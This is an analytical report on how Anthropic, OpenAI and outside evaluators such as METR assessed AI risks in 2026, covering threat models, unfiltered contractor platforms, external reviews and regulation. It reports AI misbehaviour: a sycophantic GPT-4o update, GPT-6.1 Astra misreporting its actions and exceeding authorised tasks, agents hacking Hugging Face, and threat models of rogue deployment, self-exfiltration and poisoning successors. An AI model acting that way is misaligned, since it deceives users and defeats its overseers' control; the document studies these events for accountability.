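Anthropic (2026) said the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, because a good textbook could also "significantly help" someone. The company also widened the threat model in one respect, by including weapons that would do about as much damage as COVID-19. In February it had described weapons that could do far more damage than that.

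In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects that if a model crosses a threshold and seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find a way round it. He thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold they have come to believe is wrong, even when doing so hurts them, because the idea was to agree on the response in advance.

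Anthropic can raise its own risk thresholds with its board's approval, whereas the owner of a chemical plant with 10,001 pounds of flammable gas can't raise the federal limit to 11,000. After Anthropic's change to its threshold, a worried reviewer also has to show that a model could do an expert's job, not just that it gives attackers significant help.

### Cyber misuse

None of Anthropic's four threat models covers people who use Claude to break into computers. In February the company said it was concentrating on a few especially prominent catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and other research dealt with other concerns. Mowshowitz summarises the company's argument for leaving out cyberattacks as "the harm isn't catastrophic enough on its own". He understands the argument but finds the exclusion odd, and thinks the company needs to deal with the risk in practice.

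The argument is at least coherent, since companies and governments have recovered from very expensive cyberattacks, whereas nobody can reverse a pandemic that has killed millions. But Anthropic takes a different position in its proposed framework for regulating developers, which lists offensive cyber operations as one of four priority categories of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, also stated that all its member firms had published frameworks naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026). Anthropic rewrote its policy the same month.

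Anthropic does study cyber misuse. In a separate threat intelligence report in September, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. It concluded that AI's help across all stages of an attack was a greater danger than its ability to write many exploits. Such cases can show what attackers have done, but in a risk report the company would also have to estimate how much risk remained after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justified it.

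In November Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, even though cyberattacks weren't on its list of risks to assess. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI, whose framework does track cyberattacks, had slowed the release of its Astra model by August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reports. Anthropic's managers had more freedom to decide against a delay because, unlike OpenAI, the company hadn't committed in advance to assessing this risk.

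In industry, reviewers usually decide which hazards to cover and screen them for severity in separate steps. Anthropic combined these steps by leaving cyber misuse out of the report because it judged it too mild to be a core threat. Readers therefore get no severity estimate like those a Boeing engineer could have disputed.

#### Hacking by the model itself

Cyber incidents did affect the August report's misalignment rating. Anthropic raised the rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An attack on a website counts as evidence of misalignment if Claude carries it out on its own initiative, but falls outside the core threat models if a person uses Claude to do it.

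Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen the higher rating because of uncertainty. It treated doubts about its own argument as a reason to report more risk, unlike Thiokol's managers, who treated inconclusive data as permission to launch. But the higher rating did not require the company to withdraw any model.

What counts as misalignment depends partly on intent. In February the company included innocent mistakes that an AI system makes when the stakes are high. According to Mowshowitz, the August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. He argues that the harm in recent failures at OpenAI, which led to an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, was mostly a side effect of the models pursuing something else. A review that looks for deliberate sabotage could miss a similar chain of events.

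Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment and bases its argument on eight claims. The seventh is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Its analysts work through eight pathways to catastrophe, including an AI system copying itself out of the company and one poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz rejects the seventh claim, pointing out that a company's handling of eight dangers it has listed and prepared for is little evidence of how it would handle one it hadn't thought of. Reactor analysts can also leave an initiating event off their list, but they can check the list against decades of operating records from similar plants.

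### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a gap in a threat model that Anthropic had always included. The company runs classifiers, automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It introduced them with the models it released in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't work on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

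About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with a model. They generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but Anthropic found that many vendors' screening was too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so suspicious exchanges never reached a reviewer.

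In the month the gap opened, Anthropic had justified excluding insiders by saying that the main danger was large numbers of people having access to unguarded models. It had considered how outsiders might get that access and the risk of employees stealing a model, but the contractors fit neither case.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed during the affected period. The Next Web reports the results:

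| Group | Transcripts |
| --- | --- |
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate safety testing by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen from safety testing. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

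That conclusion is plausible, but the check had limits. If the 30 tests were drawn at random from the 378 flagged ones, and 34 of the 378 were real misuse, the sample would still miss all 34 about one time in 20. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 first recognising harmful requests.

In its February report, Anthropic relied on the filters as one of its main protections against known types of weapon and rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". The company now says it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk and that February's rating should have been "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, calls the revision a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems elsewhere that it didn't know about.

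The February review did not cover the platforms, much as the inspectors' remit at Longview did not cover G Tank. But an inspection contractor had warned the mill about the tank, whereas there is no sign that anyone had warned Anthropic about the filters before it published in February, so a better procedure for handling warnings wouldn't have helped. The Nimrod's safety case, which included a fire suppression system that did not exist, is a closer comparison. An engineer could have found Anthropic's mistake quickly by sending a harmless test message through each route to the models and looking for it in the logs.

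A warning did help with a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

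## Staff objections and outside review at AI developers

Anthropic learned from an outsider about its contractors' unauthorised access. A year earlier, in April 2025, some of the expert staff who try out OpenAI's models before release warned that an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout.

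### The GPT-4o update

The updated GPT‑4o model was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A week after the release, OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new model's results on fixed sets of test questions had looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the old one, and the new model's users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such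 as emotional reliance.

The testers hadn't diagnosed the problem either. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. Managers therefore had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers", as OpenAI called them, justified holding back an update with good figures. They launched it, and the company later called that the wrong decision.

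The figures were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating. If a model learns to earn approval through flattery, users in the test will probably approve of it too. The test therefore had the same weakness as the training, much as the same flood disabled both Arkema's generators and its nitrogen system at Crosby. The fixed test questions didn't rely on users' ratings, but OpenAI later said they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The testers' impression was vague, but it pointed to a problem the other checks had missed.

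Although OpenAI can't stop a release every time someone dislikes a model's tone, a few more days of conversation with the model would have delayed this one only briefly. After the release, OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring to see that something was wrong.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if testers' impressions were the only evidence and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Under these changes, OpenAI's own managers would still decide whether to launch.

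### A release OpenAI stopped

Sixteen months later, OpenAI did block a model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

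Astra improved on earlier models in other ways, including being less prone to laziness, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. The company gave up a product launch, at least for a while, because of an internal review, which counts against the view that such reviews are only for show.

The review might not have prevailed under less outside pressure. That week, OpenAI was facing a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Jain's team also had a measured comparison with the previous model, which GPT-4o's testers had lacked. Astra shows that OpenAI will act on a hazard it already tests for, but a tester who has only a bad feeling about a model may still struggle to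 persuade the company to act.

### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

A developer can also ask outsiders to check its reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The most capable model this argument covered was Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work on its own had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

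METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is far from very low, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

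Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It should have reported that 15 employees put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50% and one gave no answer.

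METR saw only summaries of these follow-ups and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other eleven had misread the question and given answers that were too reassuring, nobody would have found out.

The form's wording may have influenced people's answers. Its title named the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well, because people in its controlled trials of how much AI helps programmers were poor at estimating the effect on their own work.

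The argument also had a gap, because Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could dramatically speed up that research before fully automating it. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator of automation in every other field without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

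#### Right for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence.

Months of use without trouble are stronger evidence for Opus 4.6 than they were for foam strikes on the space shuttle, where NASA found that such a record can be poor evidence. A great many people had a commercial reason to try to automate research with the model, and success would have been hard to hide. But this evidence became available only after Anthropic released the model. A reviewer asked to approve the release in advance would have had only the survey, the company's other internal evidence and whatever tests there was time to run.

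METR started its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May. It wrote two versions, one on the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential details or veto publication altogether, but did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

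METR mainly advised Anthropic to let employees choose a much lower probability, such as below 1%, and to survey more of them. Neither would take much work. An employee who thinks the chance is 40% would then have to say so on the form, and Anthropic would have to explain the answer.

### What METR left out

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

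No company could veto the report this time, but METR acknowledged making other concessions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part alongside the four in the report and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

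METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. It did this because its work depends on good relationships with the developers.

It is reasonable for evaluators to drop a claim they can't defend, but if they do so partly because the company would dislike it, the public gets a somewhat more favorable picture than the evaluators have themselves. Customers and regulators also need comparisons between developers to decide which ones to worry about. METR stood by its conclusions and described the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability. It ran a second exercise between August and October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

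### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the key events, but related behaviour during training went back to May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agreed scope was how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone and whether the company's planned fixes were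 adequate. OpenAI covered the wider incident in its own report, which the outside investigators hadn't seen before publication and didn't check.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on the inquiry with two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI at first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of records only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Even if they had done nothing but read for all six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent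 at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

OpenAI redacted some private information from the report. METR (2026) said at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It told readers that its decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by the worry that if a developer regretted inviting METR, it might not invite anyone after the next serious incident.

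The inquiry was still worth having. The investigators took no payment, read the agents' raw reasoning and published a 91-page report that was unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the week they would examine and kept the review of the weeks before and after for itself. In an air accident investigation, the NTSB takes charge of the wreckage and the records, and the airline can't choose the period under investigation.

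The same two organisations had deeper access to OpenAI in a separate exercise that overlapped with the aftermath. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and kept their devices on the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

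### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. On 8 October 2026 he and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before.

Korbak said managers told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she said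 she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

The three told OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that they worried the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called them a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to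 NPR, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. A company is entitled to control who reads its executives' email, and a researcher may honestly misjudge which details an outside partner is allowed to have. Korbak had also been one of the more outspoken people at OpenAI about alignment problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. But OpenAI had just shelved the model over such problems, so it was at least willing to act on concerns of that kind.

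The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who can't tell which conversation Korbak lost his job over will be safest talking to METR less, but the next outside inquiry will need someone inside the company to explain what the records mean. OpenAI could have reduced the doubt, without revealing any secret to the public, by telling each researcher in writing which rule they had broken and when.

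### Six outsiders with company laptops

That autumn, developers and evaluators were negotiating over who controls an evaluator's findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that people working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

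On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company is setting up three tiers of access, which Reuters described:

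| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly |
| 3 (METR only) | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. These are also off limits to the six. METR may say what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its reports will describe the limits on its work.

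These terms are much better than the ones METR had in the spring. The public right to dispute a redaction is probably the most valuable change, because it makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing. The exclusion for model design could still cause trouble, because an evaluator who wants to know whether people can follow a model's reasoning might need some of those details.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has weaker rights. Its review covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, including the changed threshold and the missing filters. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators because they are still learning how its models work. Their inexperience is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on a draft and correct mistakes, but a much weaker reason for it to be able to stop publication, since redactions would already protect its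 secrets. Anthropic allowed SecureBio to publish a pilot review of the previous report, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current one.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length:

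| Assessor | Task | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | One run only; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
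| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

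Apollo has also agreed not to publish important information from an employee interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means Apollo may be unable to report a hazard that an engineer describes if nobody wrote it down. Written records of hazards were often missing in the earlier cases, as with Rodney Rocha's unsent email at NASA.

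OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones objects that the company often also approves each member of the assessors' teams. All three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, evaluators were still bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that he had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all.

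Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a start and considers the four assessors credible. His more serious objection is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Those commitments include its promise after GPT-4o to take testers' impressions seriously. Someone with access to the launch records could check that promise quite easily by looking for releases that went ahead despite testers' doubts.

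### Chosen by the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who reviews them. METR doesn't accept payment for these assessments, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its list of updates. A developer therefore has no fee to withhold from METR, but it can withhold access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR's decisions about what to leave out in May, and its concern in August about deterring future invitations, suggest that she is right.

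METR's findings still have value. It publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and was working inside the company by October, so its criticism had not ended the relationship. It also published two further reviews of parts of Anthropic's August report, on 20 October and 5 November. But a developer that disliked criticism more than Anthropic does could choose a gentler reviewer or decline to renew an agreement, and the public would have trouble telling whether a mild report reflected a safe company or a lenient reviewer.

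There is no agreed standard for outside review. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice. The White House agreement that the developers signed in September didn't specify how independent reviews should work.

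Six people can't follow everything at a company that releases models every few months, but they can do far more than the Hugging Face investigators could. In a month of 20 working days, the six have 120 person-days, while the investigators had at most 18 on site at OpenAI. The six can also go back and ask for what was missing. Much will depend on whether they choose their own subjects or spend their time reviewing chapters Anthropic has already written.

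METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, which is a greater weakness than their number. The NRC manages with as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but bank examiners and resident inspectors work for agencies with legal powers, and the banks and plants can't remove them. If METR's staff find a hazard that Anthropic has left out of its risk report, they can describe it in public, but they can't make the company assess it.

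## Who can make an AI developer assess a risk

Some other bodies have powers over AI developers that an invited evaluator like METR lacks. One way to compare them is by whether each can require the developer to assess a specific risk, see the developer's evidence, demand more analysis, and stop a release.

The table gives the answers for the overseers inside Anthropic and OpenAI, for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces its rules on the most capable models), for three American states, and for a voluntary accord between six companies and the White House.

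| Body or law | Name a risk | See the evidence | Demand more analysis | Stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, but the board consults it on policy changes | Yes | Yes, by requesting an external review | Only through directors it elects |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, through its authority over management | Yes | Yes, in the same way | Yes, in the same way |
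| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, in effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Office | The code names four; the office can raise others | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, and it can run its own tests | Yes, or have a model withdrawn |
| California, SB 53 | Only those in the statute | Summaries and incident reports | Little | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only those in the statute | Filings and incident reports | Little | No |
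| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Only those in the statute | Through an auditor | A yearly audit | No |
| White House accord | Broad areas only | Through the company's own auditor | No | No |

For example, several of these bodies could object to Anthropic's decision to leave people who hack with Claude out of its core threat models, but few could change it.

### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's trust gained the power to request reviews on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. It can request a public or private review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thinks it should at least request one next time.

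If the trustees asked for a review of the decision on cyber misuse, the reviewer could criticize that decision publicly, because Anthropic's policy lets reviewers publish any concern that doesn't reveal confidential information. The policy also excludes reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with Anthropic and similar developers. But Anthropic only has to commission the review, and it can reject a recommendation to assess cyber misuse.

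A review would also come late. The August report came out 30 days after its coverage date, and reviewers get another 30 days to comment. If a reviewer had received the report on the day it was published, the comments would have been due when the information was two months old. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

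Anthropic must commission one kind of review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the redactions are that extensive. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and GovAI calls the bar very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

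That second condition may already apply. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The range is wide enough for Anthropic to disagree in good faith, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has triggered its obligation to be reviewed.

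The trust's older power is over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains from the company's stock market filing that the trustees hold a special share, which lets them elect and remove certain directors but not dismiss the chief executive themselves. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent and that the founders will probably control this committee. The trustees can therefore be sure of choosing only three of the four directors needed to vote to block a release.

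Anthropic's directors also don't take instructions from the people who elected them. They may put safety ahead of profit because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say this structure gives the company wide leeway to judge whether it is serving that purpose.

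The board could order an assessment of cyber misuse at any time, since the chief executive answers to it. But the scaling policy doesn't prompt the board to do so, because risk reports normally reach it only after management has approved them. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports that the company has broken its policy. Staff can make these reports anonymously, and the policy promises protection from retaliation. Because the reports are about breaches of the policy, they don't cover an engineer's concern that the policy itself leaves out a serious hazard.

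OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than anyone at Anthropic below the full board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated its terms in October 2025, when OpenAI's non-profit parent reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation. The committee, which is part of the non-profit, can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It could therefore hold back a model over a hazard that isn't on the company's list, such as persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in April 2025.

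The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, cannot sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety matters, those directors must consider only the business's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also has to notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

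These terms are strong, but the committee must choose to use them. At the time of the agreement, its other members also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its managers judged the model not good enough, so that case doesn't show what the committee would do if the managers wanted to launch.

### Europe's minimum list

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

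The Act defines systemic risk broadly, by its possible effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice, published in July 2025, makes this more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
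- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people making high-stakes decisions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic therefore has to assess the risk of cyberattacks, even though they are not among the core threats in its risk reports, and OpenAI has to assess the risk of manipulation, even though it no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework. Both companies send the results to the AI Office in a confidential report for each model, so the public may see only a summary.

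Beyond the four named risks, the code requires a signatory to list other risks that its model might pose to the public interests named in the Act. The signatory has to draw on what it knows about the model and similar ones, on past incidents, and on information from the AI Office and the Act's panel of independent scientists. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic by considering the nature of each, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It must analyse the systemic ones in the same way as the four named risks.

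A flagged hazard thus has a formal route into the review, which it lacks at Anthropic. If the AI Office tells developers about a new danger, they have to consider it and explain to the office how they chose the risks on their list. They can still conclude that the danger isn't systemic, and a developer that wants a short list has a strong incentive to do so. Much depends on whether the office reads the explanations critically.

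The scientific panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission has had its full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

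Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does, but it has more room to argue about what those duties require.

Unlike California's law, the Act may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, because it applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, might be such a model.

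### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal models. Developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

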